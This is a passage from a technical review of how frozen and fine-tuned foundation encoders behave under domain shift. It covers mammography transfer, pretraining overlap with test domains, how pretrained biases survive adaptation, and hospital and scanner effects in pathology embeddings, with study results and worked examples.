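For diagnosis, MammoCLIP lost its advantage on other datasets, where it and DINOv2, a general encoder, both scored 0.32. Germani and colleagues suggest that the heads overfitted to dataset-specific details, since MammoCLIP's embeddings form a separate cluster for each dataset. But the embeddings from GLORIA, an encoder for chest X-rays, showed no such clusters, and its score fell almost as far as MammoCLIP's, from 0.68 to 0.28.

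Some of the fall must come from the labels. The Lebanese dataset has 1,993 benign images and only two malignant ones, while the Iraqi dataset has 125 malignant images and no benign ones. A head trained on the Iraqi images has no benign examples to learn from, so it can't learn to recognise them, however good the features are.

The pooled head, which appears to recover most of the loss, was trained on labelled images from every dataset in the test. Its 0.65 is therefore best compared with the 0.73 for testing on the same dataset. The table has no results for a pooled head at a hospital that supplied no training data.

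DANN, an adversarial method that tries to make domains indistinguishable, lowered the diagnosis score to 0.54. Germani and colleagues found that the features carried much more information about the dataset (mutual information of 0.26) than about the diagnosis (0.07), so removing dataset information may also have removed some diagnostic information. Class proportions probably contributed too. About 64% of the Lebanese images are benign, and if the adapter made the two datasets look identical, the head would also classify about 64% of the Iraqi images as benign, whatever their true proportion. In the Ben-David bound, this lowers d and raises λ.

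DANN didn't align the datasets. The average distance between their features rose from 5.75 to 101.39, although part of that increase may only be because the adapter produced larger numbers. FairDisCO and FADES extend the same adversarial approach with terms that bring images with the same label together or separate information about the dataset from information about the task. They did better than DANN on diagnosis but no better than plain pooling. A mixture of experts, which trains several heads and weights their predictions differently for each image, didn't help either.

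GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) leaves the features alone and changes how much each dataset counts in training. It minimises

max over q of Σ q_d × L_d

where L_d is the head's average loss on dataset d, and the weights q_d add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the worst dataset. With losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, ordinary training on three equally large datasets minimises the average, 0.47, while GroupDRO works on the 0.9.

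For breast density, this method raised MammoCLIP's score from 0.59 to 0.66 and halved the variation between datasets. It also improved density scores for GLORIA, CLIP and DINOv2. For diagnosis, it scored lower than plain pooling with every encoder except MedCLIP, whose score stayed at 0.32. Germani and colleagues attribute the poor diagnosis results to the uneven labels.

The study also looked at groups with few images. Breast density classes A and D make up 11% and 9% of the data, and women under 40 and over 70 about 10% each. GroupDRO noticeably improved results for class A, which the other heads predicted poorly. GroupDRO and DANN both averaged about zero on a measure that adds the difference in true-positive rates between datasets to the difference in false-positive rates. Zero would mean equal treatment, but individual values ranged from about −0.3 to 0.2, so the averages are near zero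 partly because positive and negative gaps cancel out. The paper gives no scores by age group, only example images, so its evidence on subgroups is mostly about breast density.

### How much had pretraining already covered?

An encoder may do well in a "new" domain because its pretraining data included similar images. The best test is to remove a domain from pretraining and then evaluate the encoder on it. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues did this for drawings, paintings and other artistic renderings in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million web images and tested them with zero-shot classification.

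| Pretraining images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renderings |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renderings | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

More than half of the ordinary model's accuracy on renderings therefore depended on pretraining on renderings or images that share some of their features. The proportion was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. Removing only near-copies of the test images would have left renderings in the training data, since an earlier dataset cleaned that way still contained at least 11 million of them.

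In the 2022 comparison of probing and fine-tuning, the frozen CLIP probe led by 18 points on ImageNet-R, a set of renderings. This may be partly because CLIP had learned features for such images in pretraining, and fine-tuning on photographs damaged them. The result is therefore more relevant to a developer whose target domain resembles the pretraining data than to one whose images are of a kind the encoder has never processed.

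*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that pretraining on more varied domains improved accuracy even on domains left out of the training data. However, models trained on some classes from the test domain often did slightly worse on its other classes than models trained without any data from that domain.

A model can also fail on images similar to those in its pretraining data. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured how closely each test image resembled its nearest match in a pretraining set of 400 million images. This similarity predicted accuracy only weakly. The strength of the original CLIP model's match between the image and its correct class name was a much better predictor.

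Teterwak and colleagues used this match to split five standard benchmarks. The best single adaptation method scored 84.7% on well-matched images and 57.1% on poorly matched ones. They call the poorly matched images "out-of-pretraining", but they split the benchmarks by CLIP's performance, not by what its training data contained. Some of these images are hard in any case, since even a model trained with target labels scored 75.8% on them, compared with 91.0% on the well-matched images. The result shows that adaptation rarely makes up for weak pretrained features, but not that the domains were unfamiliar.

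*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* tried to make an existing CLIP model forget DomainNet by training it until a classifier could not distinguish DomainNet images from random noise. Accuracy was 14 points lower on clip art and 12 points lower on sketches than after similar training without the forgetting step. It was also 3 points lower on ImageNet and an average of 4 points lower across 33 other datasets, so the procedure damaged more than it was meant to. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained from scratch, which gives cleaner evidence.

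The evidence is weaker for medical encoders. DinoBloom's pretraining data included all three blood-cell targets but not Acevedo, the source. The overlap with MLL23 is easy to miss because DinoBloom's developers described that dataset as internal and used another name for it. Yet DinoBloom-L came only tenth on MLL23, and when Acevedo was the target, DinoBloom transferred better than any other encoder. Neither result is what we would expect if seeing a dataset during pretraining inflated DinoBloom's scores on it, but Acevedo may just be an easy dataset.

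To test the effect directly, Sharma and Tapadiva fine-tuned a small DINOv2 on one target dataset at a time, then trained a new head on Acevedo. Macro-F1 rose on every target. Matek and MLL23 each gained most from fine-tuning on their own images, while Raabin gained about as much from fine-tuning on Matek as from its own images. Fine-tuning on a target's own images raised macro-F1 more than fine-tuning on the other two datasets did on average, by 0.13 for Matek, 0.12 for MLL23 and 0.06 for Raabin. The fine-tuning used cell-type labels, which ordinary self-supervised pretraining does not, so pretraining on a target's images could have a smaller effect.

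Results from pathology also suggest a modest effect. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compared encoders on tumour images from a public archive and from elsewhere. For encoders pretrained on the archive, a robustness measure was a median of 1.36 times as high on the archive's images as on the others. For the remaining encoders, the median was 1.26. The encoder with the largest ratio, 2.5, still ranked first without the archive's images.

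Test images collected after a model's release can still come from a domain it saw in pretraining. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, tested forecasting models on data recorded after every model's release. Pretrained models had their largest advantage on visits to Wikipedia pages, the type of data that made up most of the pretraining set of one model, TimesFM. TimesFM's lead over the rival Chronos models was also larger there than elsewhere. Only one domain showed this pattern, so familiarity may not be the whole explanation, but a frozen image model could similarly do better on next year's X-rays from a hospital whose older X-rays were in its pretraining set.

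Separating patients between training and test sets is not enough to ensure that the test data come from new institutions. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, found a pathology benchmark whose training and test sets shared no patients, but every institution in the test set also appeared in the training set. The audit covered the data used to train language models on top of frozen encoders. It left out the encoders' pretraining data because that data is often not public.

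*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends reporting separately whether the test data was new to the head, to any adaptation step and to pretraining. It also warns that possible exposure to the test data does not prove that a score is inflated. A hospital choosing an encoder will learn most by testing the candidates on its own labelled images, provided those images have never been in a public dataset.

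## Do biases learned in pretraining survive adaptation?

Biases learned in pretraining often survive adaptation, especially when the target data contain nothing to correct them. Rebalancing the target data can remove some of these biases, and in the most direct comparison this worked better with full fine-tuning than with a frozen encoder. But some biases have survived even full fine-tuning on balanced data. In many tasks, the target data are also biased enough to cause the same faults in a model with no pretraining.

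Stereotypes in a pretrained model may carry over to the adapted model and cause harm there. This idea is usually called the bias transfer hypothesis, a name Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. Researchers call bias in the pretrained model upstream and bias in the adapted model downstream. A correlation between the two doesn't show that upstream bias causes downstream bias, because the text used for pretraining and the text used for the new task contain the same prejudices. Experiments that deliberately change the pretrained model, the new task's data or both are more informative.

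### How training can leave a bias in place

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a linear classifier to show how a bias can survive adaptation. Suppose pretraining has produced the weights (1, 2), so that an input (x₁, x₂) gets the score x₁ + 2x₂. Suppose also that x₂ is irrelevant to the new task and always zero in the target data. As with feature distortion, training changes the classifier only along directions present in the training data, so the second weight stays at 2 however long training lasts.

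If training ends with weights of (3, 2), the classifier does well on the target data. The input (−1, 0) scores −3, which means a 5% probability of class 1. But (−1, 2) scores 1, which means a 73% probability. Testing on more target data wouldn't reveal the effect of the second weight, because x₂ is zero there as well. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would gradually reduce the 2. Without it, training leaves the weights unchanged in at least one direction whenever the dataset has fewer examples than each input has numbers.

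A frozen encoder also preserves a bias when the developer replaces the old head with a newly trained one, because the encoder still responds to the biased cue as it did before. Suppose an encoder outputs (1, 1) for a dog and (−1, −1) for a cat, and a yellow square in the corner of the image raises the second feature by 3. A new head with weights (0.5, 0.5) gives dogs a score of 1 and cats −1. A cat with a yellow square has the embedding (−1, 2) and scores 0.5, so the classifier labels it a dog.

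The head can learn to ignore the square. Weights of (1, 0) separate the animals just as well and give a cat the same score with or without the square. But nothing in training favors those weights unless some target images contain the square. Even then, the head may only partly ignore it, because the second feature may also carry information the task needs. In a real encoder, the square may also change different features in different images, and a linear head can't cancel all those changes at once. Full fine-tuning can change how the encoder responds to the square.

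### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

Salman and colleagues tested whether biases survive adaptation with a method borrowed from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a trigger in the training data. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels, so the square became a sign of "dog". They then pretrained ResNet-18 networks on either the altered or the original images, and adapted them to other image collections with no squares in the training data. They measured bias as the share of correctly classified test images that the classifier got wrong once a square was added.

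With frozen encoders, pretraining on the altered images made the square cause more errors across the target datasets. The effect was smaller after full fine-tuning but still present. Marking a small fraction of the dogs was enough to produce it. Marking more of them made the original ImageNet classifier more sensitive to the square, but the adapted classifiers showed no clear trend. The strength of the bias in the pretrained model therefore did not reliably predict how much of it would carry over.

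Salman and colleagues then added squares to the target training images at random, regardless of class. This removed the bias under full fine-tuning but only part of it when the encoder was frozen.

That contrast is the best direct evidence that freezing makes a pretrained bias harder to correct, although it comes from one artificial mark and one small network. In a test on CIFAR-10 with no squares in the target training data, several other architectures also inherited the bias when frozen. After full fine-tuning, they seemed more resistant to it than ResNet-18. The frozen encoders in these experiments still updated the averages stored in their normalisation layers, so an image's embedding could change slightly, which would not happen with an encoder behind an interface.

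### People, faces and fences

Natural biases are harder to isolate than a yellow square. Salman and colleagues selected pictures from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, so that dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. They then adapted a model trained on these pictures to 485 new pictures of each animal, all without people. As in the linear example, the bias survived adaptation to target data that lacked the biased feature. With both frozen and fully fine-tuned encoders, the classifier's performance still depended heavily on whether people were in the picture.

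The next experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, to classify faces as young or old. The biased pretraining set had 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women, but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. A control set had 2,500 of each. Salman and colleagues then adapted the model pretrained on each set to target sets of 10,000 other faces. These target sets were all women, 80% women or half women, with equal numbers of young and old people within each gender.

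In all three cases, the model with biased pretraining remained more sensitive to gender than the control, whether or not the encoder was frozen. Full fine-tuning on balanced data had removed the yellow-square bias but did not remove this one. This may be because a square has nothing to do with what a dog looks like, whereas many of the features that distinguish men's faces from women's may also help to show age, so training can't simply discard them. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

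The last experiments used the ordinary version of ImageNet. Its classes include "chain-link fence" and "tennis ball", and classifiers trained on it react strongly to a wire pattern or a round yellow shape on any picture. CIFAR-10 has neither class. Yet when Salman and colleagues laid the wire pattern over CIFAR-10 test images, classifiers adapted from ImageNet assigned a disproportionate share of them to particular classes, whether the encoder was frozen or fully fine-tuned. Classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 did not. This comparison matters because a pattern that covers part of a picture could confuse any classifier. The yellow shape had a similar effect.

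### When the target data are biased too

Steed and colleagues reached a less worrying conclusion about pretrained bias in language models. They fully fine-tuned RoBERTa, a text model with 125 million weights, on two tasks: predicting people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and detecting toxic comments among about 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages.

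In some tests, the researchers altered the pretrained model before fine-tuning by adding random noise to its word embeddings, applying a debiasing method to them, or replacing all the pretrained weights with random ones. In other tests, they changed the target data. The table shows how strongly each resulting model's pattern of bias across occupations, or across terms such as "gay" and "Jewish", correlated with that of the ordinary fine-tuned model. A correlation of 1 would mean the same pattern.

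| Change | Occupations | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise in the word embeddings | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Debiased word embeddings, at 50 times the standard strength | 0.96 | not tested |
| No pretraining | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation | 0.94 | not applicable |
| No comments that mention the identity terms | not applicable | 0.93 |
| No such comments and no pretraining | not applicable | 0.09 |

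In occupation classification, the pretrained model had little effect on bias. At every level of debiasing, the classifier was about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a man's biography as from a woman's. A model with no pretraining had almost the same pattern of bias, so the biographies alone were enough to produce it.

In a regression analysis, bias was also more strongly associated with the target data than with the pretrained model. A 10% increase in the share of an occupation's biographies that were about women corresponded to a 6.5% rise in the rate of correct predictions for women relative to men. A large reduction in the pretrained model's association between gender and occupation (the size of the change for nurses after debiasing) corresponded to a change of only 0.5%. The difference was smaller for toxic comments. A 10% increase in the share of an identity term's mentions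 that were toxic corresponded to 6.3% more false alarms, and a typical increase in the pretrained model's negative associations corresponded to 3.7% more.

The last two rows of the table are the study's best evidence for bias transfer. Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned the identity terms, so neither model could learn about them from the target data. The pretrained model still had nearly the same pattern of bias, while the model without pretraining did not. The pretrained model also classified the single word "gay" as toxic, presumably because of how people use the word on the web.

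Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this work with BERT, a similar model that they also fully fine-tuned. Again, changes to the pretrained model made little difference, and balancing the pronouns didn't help. But biographies also contain other words that indicate gender, such as "mother", so Baksi and colleagues used BERT's embeddings to find the 75 common words closest to "he" and "she", then deleted those words from the biographies. This reduced the gender gap for every occupation. The earlier rebalancing therefore failed at least partly because of a poor choice of what to balance.

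### Overwriting a bias with new images

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) found in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* that even a small change to the target data can outweigh an image encoder's bias when training updates all the weights. They pretrained one ResNet-50 to recognise gender in CelebA, which made gender a prominent feature, and trained control models to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fully fine-tuned each model to recognise one of 11 other attributes, using 1,024 images.

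The gender model produced a larger gap in false alarms between women and men than the most biased control for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), but not for seven others. Bias transferred more when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the target data and when it was harder to detect than gender. Adding target images reduced the transferred bias, and the gender model and the control became equally fair at about 512 images for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

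Wang and Russakovsky also tried to correct the bias of existing encoders, including MoCo, a self-supervised model. In one experiment, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. A classifier fine-tuned on data with this share had an AUROC of 0.88, and its false-positive rate was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Raising women's share to 30% in the training data, but not in the test data, reduced the gap to 27 points with the same AUROC. At 40%, the gap was 5 points and the AUROC was 0.85. Reweighting existing images, which requires no new data, also reduced the gap, but only to 17 points at 40%.

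The second kind of bias they studied was a lack of variety in the pretraining data. Dollar Street is a collection of images of household objects from around the world, including poorer regions that are rare in ImageNet. With 128 training images, 10% of them from Dollar Street, an encoder pretrained on ImageNet recognised 8.4% of Dollar Street objects. An encoder pretrained on GeoDE, a more geographically varied collection, recognised 13.1%. When Dollar Street's share rose to 20%, the ImageNet encoder reached 21.7%. A few relevant images can therefore help more than a better encoder, although the GeoDE encoder would probably have gained from them too.

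### Removing a bias before adaptation

If bias learned in pretraining can survive adaptation, its removal might too. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, first trained RoBERTa on one task while discouraging a known bias. For hate speech, they penalised the model when deleting a group name such as "Muslim" changed its prediction. They then replaced the head and fully fine-tuned the model on a different dataset, without further bias mitigation.

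Some of the improvement carried over. A classifier fine-tuned directly on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, correctly left unflagged 73% of 25,000 harmless newspaper sentences that mentioned such groups. This rose to 77% when the model was first trained normally on another hate-speech dataset, and to 81% when that training also penalized the bias. Fine-tuning directly on the Stormfront data with the same penalty gave 84%, so correcting the bias during adaptation still worked best in this test. The approach failed for working out whom a pronoun refers to, where training on a first task increased gender bias and penalizing the bias during that training offset only part of the increase.

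Steed and colleagues found that editing word embeddings before fine-tuning had almost no effect. Jin and colleagues instead changed the whole model, using a task close to the final one, which may explain why more of their effect lasted.

They also expected that freezing the improved encoder would better preserve the benefit. The table compares the share of harmless texts the classifier left unflagged, followed by its task score (F1 for hate speech, accuracy for toxic posts). The harmless texts were newspaper sentences for the first two transfers and posts in African American English for the third.

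| Transfer | Unflagged, frozen | Unflagged, fine-tuned | Task score, frozen | Task score, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront to Gab, another social network | 84.5% | 75.3% | 45.4 | 49.9 |
| Gab to Stormfront | 64.6% | 81.2% | 47.3 | 56.4 |
| One set of toxic posts to another | 64.8% | 81.2% | 83.3 | 91.2 |

Freezing reduced bias in only one of the three transfers and lowered the task score in all of them. Jin and colleagues suggest that a head on a frozen encoder is more limited and so relies on simple cues such as group names. A less biased encoder therefore doesn't guarantee a less biased classifier.

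### Does freezing explain the disagreement?

Wang and Russakovsky attribute the difference between their findings and those of Salman and colleagues to freezing. The table below compares the results of attempts to correct the bias through the target data.

| Experiment | Weights trained | Result of correcting the target data |
|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, yellow square | head only | part of the bias remained |
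| Salman and colleagues, yellow square | all | bias removed |
| Salman and colleagues, age and gender | head only, or all | bias remained in both cases |
| Wang and Russakovsky, facial attributes | all | much smaller bias, similar AUROC |
| Steed and colleagues, occupations | all | almost no change |
| Baksi and colleagues, occupations | all | smaller bias after deleting 75 words, no change after rebalancing |

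Freezing accounts for the difference between the first two rows. It can't account for the rest, because full fine-tuning had results ranging from complete removal of the bias to almost no change.

The content of the target data explains more. The biographies that Steed and colleagues used were themselves biased, so even a neutral encoder would have produced a biased classifier. Salman and colleagues used target data that either lacked the biased cue or balanced it, so any bias in their results had to come from pretraining. When Steed and colleagues removed the identity terms from their data, they too found that the pretrained bias persisted. The two findings are therefore compatible, because biased target data can hide the effect of pretraining, while target data without the relevant cue leave it in place.

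Wang and Russakovsky also tried a stronger correction. They chose the training proportions that gave the best combination of fairness and AUROC, which could mean correcting beyond simple balance. This requires knowing which bias to look for and having labels for it.

Evidence on frozen encoders is limited. Wang and Russakovsky mention earlier work in which retraining only the last layer overcame a spurious correlation, but that work used the whole CelebA training set, about 130,000 images. A hospital with a few hundred labelled X-rays has much less data for correcting a bias.

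### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A probe's fairness can depend heavily on the encoder. *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) trained a linear probe to predict the label "attractive" in CelebA while the encoder's pretraining continued, without letting the probe affect the encoder. After 49 passes through the data, the probe was 72.0% accurate, with a gap of 3.2% between men and women on a standard fairness measure. After 200 passes, accuracy had risen to 75.8% and the gap to 31.7%. The probe's task and labels stayed the same, so the increase came from changes in the encoder. But "attractive" is correlated with gender in CelebA, and the later encoder may have made that correlation easier for the probe to exploit.

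*From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) found no clear transfer of social bias from frozen encoders. The researchers took ten versions of CLIP with similar accuracy but different levels of social bias, and connected each to a frozen language model that answers questions about images and writes captions. They trained only a two-layer connector between the two models, which serves as an adapter on the encoder's output. None of the 28 correlations between bias before and after adaptation was statistically significant.

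Ramos and colleagues suggest that the connector makes the different encoders' outputs alike. The average similarity between the models' embedding spaces rose from 0.940 before the connector to 0.994 after it. This is plausible because the connector was trained on more than half a million captioned images and had to match a fixed language model. A linear probe trained on a few hundred labels is much less likely to have this effect. The study could also have missed a real effect, because with only ten models, even the strongest correlation, 0.61, was not statistically significant. Nor would a correlation detect a bias that all ten encoders shared and passed on equally.

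Adapting a language model by prompting also leaves all its weights fixed, although it adds no new head. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured how often four models linked each of 40 occupations to a man or a woman, before and after prompting. The before and after results had a correlation of at least 0.94 for every model, so prompting kept the same occupational stereotypes, but it sometimes weakened them. For the largest model, Llama 3 70B, the average gap between male and female pronouns dropped from 22% to 10% when the prompt gave instructions but no examples.

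Adapters inside a frozen model fall between these cases and full fine-tuning, and two earlier papers on LoRA seem to disagree about them. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) trained a toxic language model on non-toxic text. The model mostly stayed toxic with small LoRA modules and changed more with full fine-tuning. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) compared the two methods on ordinary image and text tasks and found no consistent difference in subgroup gaps. Both results could be right if a small adapter lacks the capacity to undo an existing behaviour but is no worse than full fine-tuning when neither is used to remove a bias.

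Even full fine-tuning doesn't always reduce inherited bias. In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* (2026), fine-tuning speech encoders to transcribe speech improved their overall performance but barely changed the bias between groups of speakers.

Two medical studies changed the demographic mix of the pretraining data. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) pretrained disease classifiers on synthetic scans, then fine-tuned them on real ones. Some synthetic sets represented demographic groups equally, and others copied the uneven proportions of the real data. Pretraining on balanced sets gave better results than using real scans alone, and pretraining on uneven sets gave worse results. Both differences persisted at every amount of real data tested, unlike the CelebA biases that disappeared after a few thousand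 images.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) found much less benefit from balancing. It measured the difference between the highest and lowest false-positive rates among racial groups. Replacing the natural pretraining data with race-balanced data changed this difference significantly in only 15 of 78 comparisons, increasing it in seven and reducing it in eight. Changing the pretraining method had an effect more often, in 19 to 30 of every 52 comparisons. The two studies may disagree partly because they used different measures. The synthetic-image study measured average performance and the performance of the worst-performing group, which can both improve while the gap between groups stays the same.

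## Do hospital and scanner differences in the features affect diagnoses?

Hospital and scanner differences can change diagnoses. The risk is greatest when hospital and disease are correlated in the training data, because the classifier can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Even without such a correlation, the same slide can get a different result on another scanner. Developers can reduce the problem without changing the encoder, but the best-supported method needs training slides scanned on several machines. Most of this evidence comes from pathology.

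### How a hospital marks its slides

To make a digital slide, a laboratory preserves the tissue with chemicals, cuts a slice a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, stains it and scans it. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) describes how each step affects the image. Laboratories differ in how they preserve tissue, how thickly they slice it and which batch of stain they use. Scanners differ in colour response, resolution, image compression and software. Two slices of the same tumour can therefore look quite different.

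Self-supervised pretraining rewards an encoder for capturing any pattern that recurs in the images, so the features describe the stain and the scanner as well as the tissue. The stain and scanner features become a shortcut when hospitals differ in their case mix, as with the pneumonia X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. If most of the malignant training slides come from one cancer centre, a head can do well just by recognising that centre's stain. At another hospital with a similar stain, it would classify almost every slide as malignant.

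BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes a model that confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because the sample came from a hospital that the model had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

### Predicting the hospital from the embedding

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested how strongly the embeddings of ten pathology models reflect the medical centre a sample came from. They used 2,000 small tissue patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive, covering five cancer types and five centres. A linear classifier on the embeddings identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only about 69% to 83%. For an eleventh model, trained on a small dataset of a single tissue, accuracy was lower for both the centre (69%) and the cancer type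 (49%).

When a nearest-neighbour classifier got the cancer type wrong, de Jong and colleagues checked how often the misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the misclassified patch. By chance, 20% would have. With the Phikon-v2 encoder, the figure was over 95% among the closest neighbours.

Some of this signal may come from the individual slide rather than the hospital. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) identified which of nine prostate slides from one hospital a patch came from with 81% to 90% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Classifiers that graded tissue with 72% to 80% accuracy on slides they had trained on reached 47% to 60% on a new slide. The TCGA test used ten patches from each slide, so if patches from the same slide were in both the training and test sets, recognising the slide would have helped identify the centre.

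A test on new patients rules out this explanation for scanners. In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to recognise five scanners from one set of patients' slides and tested it on slides from other patients. The classifier was at least 98.6% accurate with each of eight encoders. Each scanner evidently changes the features in much the same way regardless of the patient.

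### The PathoROB robustness index

An embedding can encode both the hospital and the disease almost perfectly, so high accuracy at predicting the hospital doesn't show which influences the embedding more. PathoROB, a benchmark published by Kömen and colleagues in *Nature Communications* in 2026, compares the two influences. According to BIFOLD, it contains about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, in 28 biological classes.

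For each patch, PathoROB finds the patches from other slides with the most similar embeddings. It counts SO neighbours, which have the same class but come from another hospital, and OS neighbours, which have another class but come from the same hospital. The robustness index is

SO / (SO + OS)

with both counts added up over all patches. Suppose the five nearest neighbours of a tumour patch from hospital A are as follows.

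| Neighbour | Tissue | Hospital | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tumour | A | neither |
| 2 | healthy | A | OS |
| 3 | tumour | B | SO |
| 4 | healthy | A | OS |
| 5 | healthy | B | neither |

The first neighbour matches in both respects and the fifth in neither, so they can't show whether tissue or hospital matters more. The index for this patch alone would be 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. If a second patch had four SO neighbours and one OS neighbour, the index for the two together would be 5/8, or 0.63. An index of 1 would mean that only the tissue class matters in this comparison, and 0 that only the hospital does. (De Jong and colleagues used an earlier version that divides the number of same-class neighbours by the number of same-hospital neighbours and can exceed 1, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.)

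Ebbert and Della Corte report that the 20 encoders in PathoROB scored from 0.463 to 0.877 for robustness. Encoders trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69), and those trained on both images and text also did well. Thiringer and colleagues found a similar advantage for image-and-text encoders when they compared scanners, but in their comparison neither encoder size nor the amount of training data reliably predicted robustness.

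*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* points out a weakness in the index, which leaves out patches with no SO or OS neighbours. On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node slides, only 10% to 46% of patches counted, depending on the encoder, so the index compared encoders on different patches. Even so, when training data linked the hospital to the diagnosis, linear probes lost less accuracy if their encoder had a higher index, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 across three datasets. The test images came from hospitals that were also in the training data.

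### Training on data that link hospital and diagnosis

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, measured how hospital differences in the features affect the diagnosis of a whole slide. They tested six frozen encoders on four datasets, each with two classes and two hospitals. The datasets covered benign and malignant skin tumours, lymph nodes with and without cancer, two types of breast cancer, and two types of lung cancer. They varied the link between hospital and class in the training data, but kept the number of training slides fixed and always tested on slides with no link. A fall in accuracy therefore indicates that the classifier had learned to use the hospital as a cue for the class.

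They measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when hospital and class are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. For two hospitals and two classes,

V = √(χ²/M), where χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E

M is the number of slides, O is the number observed in each combination of hospital and class, and E is the number expected if hospital and class were unrelated. Suppose two hospitals each supply 100 slides, with 75 malignant at one and 25 at the other. The expected number in each of the four combinations is 50, and the observed number differs from it by 25, so χ² is 4 × 25²/50 = 50, and V is √(50/200) = 0.5. The real pneumonia rates of 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH would give a V of about 0.43 if both had supplied the same number of X-rays.

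The researchers trained classifiers at V = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and plotted balanced accuracy, the average recall of the two classes, against V. Their summary score, AUCC, is the area under this curve. If balanced accuracy were 90%, 88%, 85%, 78% and 60% at the five levels, the AUCC would be

0.25 × (90/2 + 88 + 85 + 78 + 60/2) = 81.5

The table shows the scores for ABMIL, a head that gives each patch of a slide a weight and combines them.

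| Encoder | Skin | Lymph nodes | Breast | Lung | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.4 | 79.1 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 85.0 |
| KEEP | 82.0 | 54.8 | 85.7 | 83.4 | 76.5 |
| Virchow2 | 88.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| UNI2 | 87.6 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 69.1 | 71.9 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 65.2 | 67.4 | 67.7 |
| Kaiko | 82.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 63.0 | 67.3 |

Balanced accuracy fell as V rose for every encoder and dataset. On breast cancer, it fell much less for CONCH and KEEP, the two encoders trained on images and text, than for the others. TransMIL, a more complex head than ABMIL, scored an average of 1.2 points lower.

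An AUCC score doesn't show whether a classifier relies on the hospital or is just poor. A classifier with a balanced accuracy of 81.5% at every V would get the same score as the one in the example. KEEP's 54.8 on lymph nodes is close to the 50 expected from guessing, so its features may not suit that task at any V. The score also includes V = 1, where all the training slides of one class come from one hospital, so nothing in the data favours learning the disease over learning the hospital.

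### The same slide on different scanners

Scanners can also change results when the training data contain no deliberate link. Thiringer and colleagues scanned 384 breast cancer slides on five machines and computed embeddings with 14 frozen encoders. They used heads trained on TCGA slides to predict the tumour's grade and hormone status, among other things. AUROC was mostly similar across the scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted. A cut-off chosen for one scanner could therefore flag too many or too few patients on another, even though the predictions ranked patients in nearly the same order on both.

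Henriksen and colleagues counted how often such shifts changed the predicted outcome for patients with bowel cancer. For each of 2,875 patients, one slice of tumour was prepared and scanned in Britain, and another was stained and scanned on five machines in Norway. Ordinary heads on frozen features predicted a good outcome from one image and a poor outcome from the other in about 20% of same-patient image pairs with the encoder Hibou-L, and in 7% to 10% with the six best encoders.

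*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (Chai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported more encouraging results for soft-tissue tumours. It found that UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN were fairly robust to changes of stain and scanner, especially when the training data included a few slides with different stains. But the study mainly measured accuracy, as Thiringer and colleagues note, so it could have missed shifts in the predicted probabilities.

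### Correcting the images or the features

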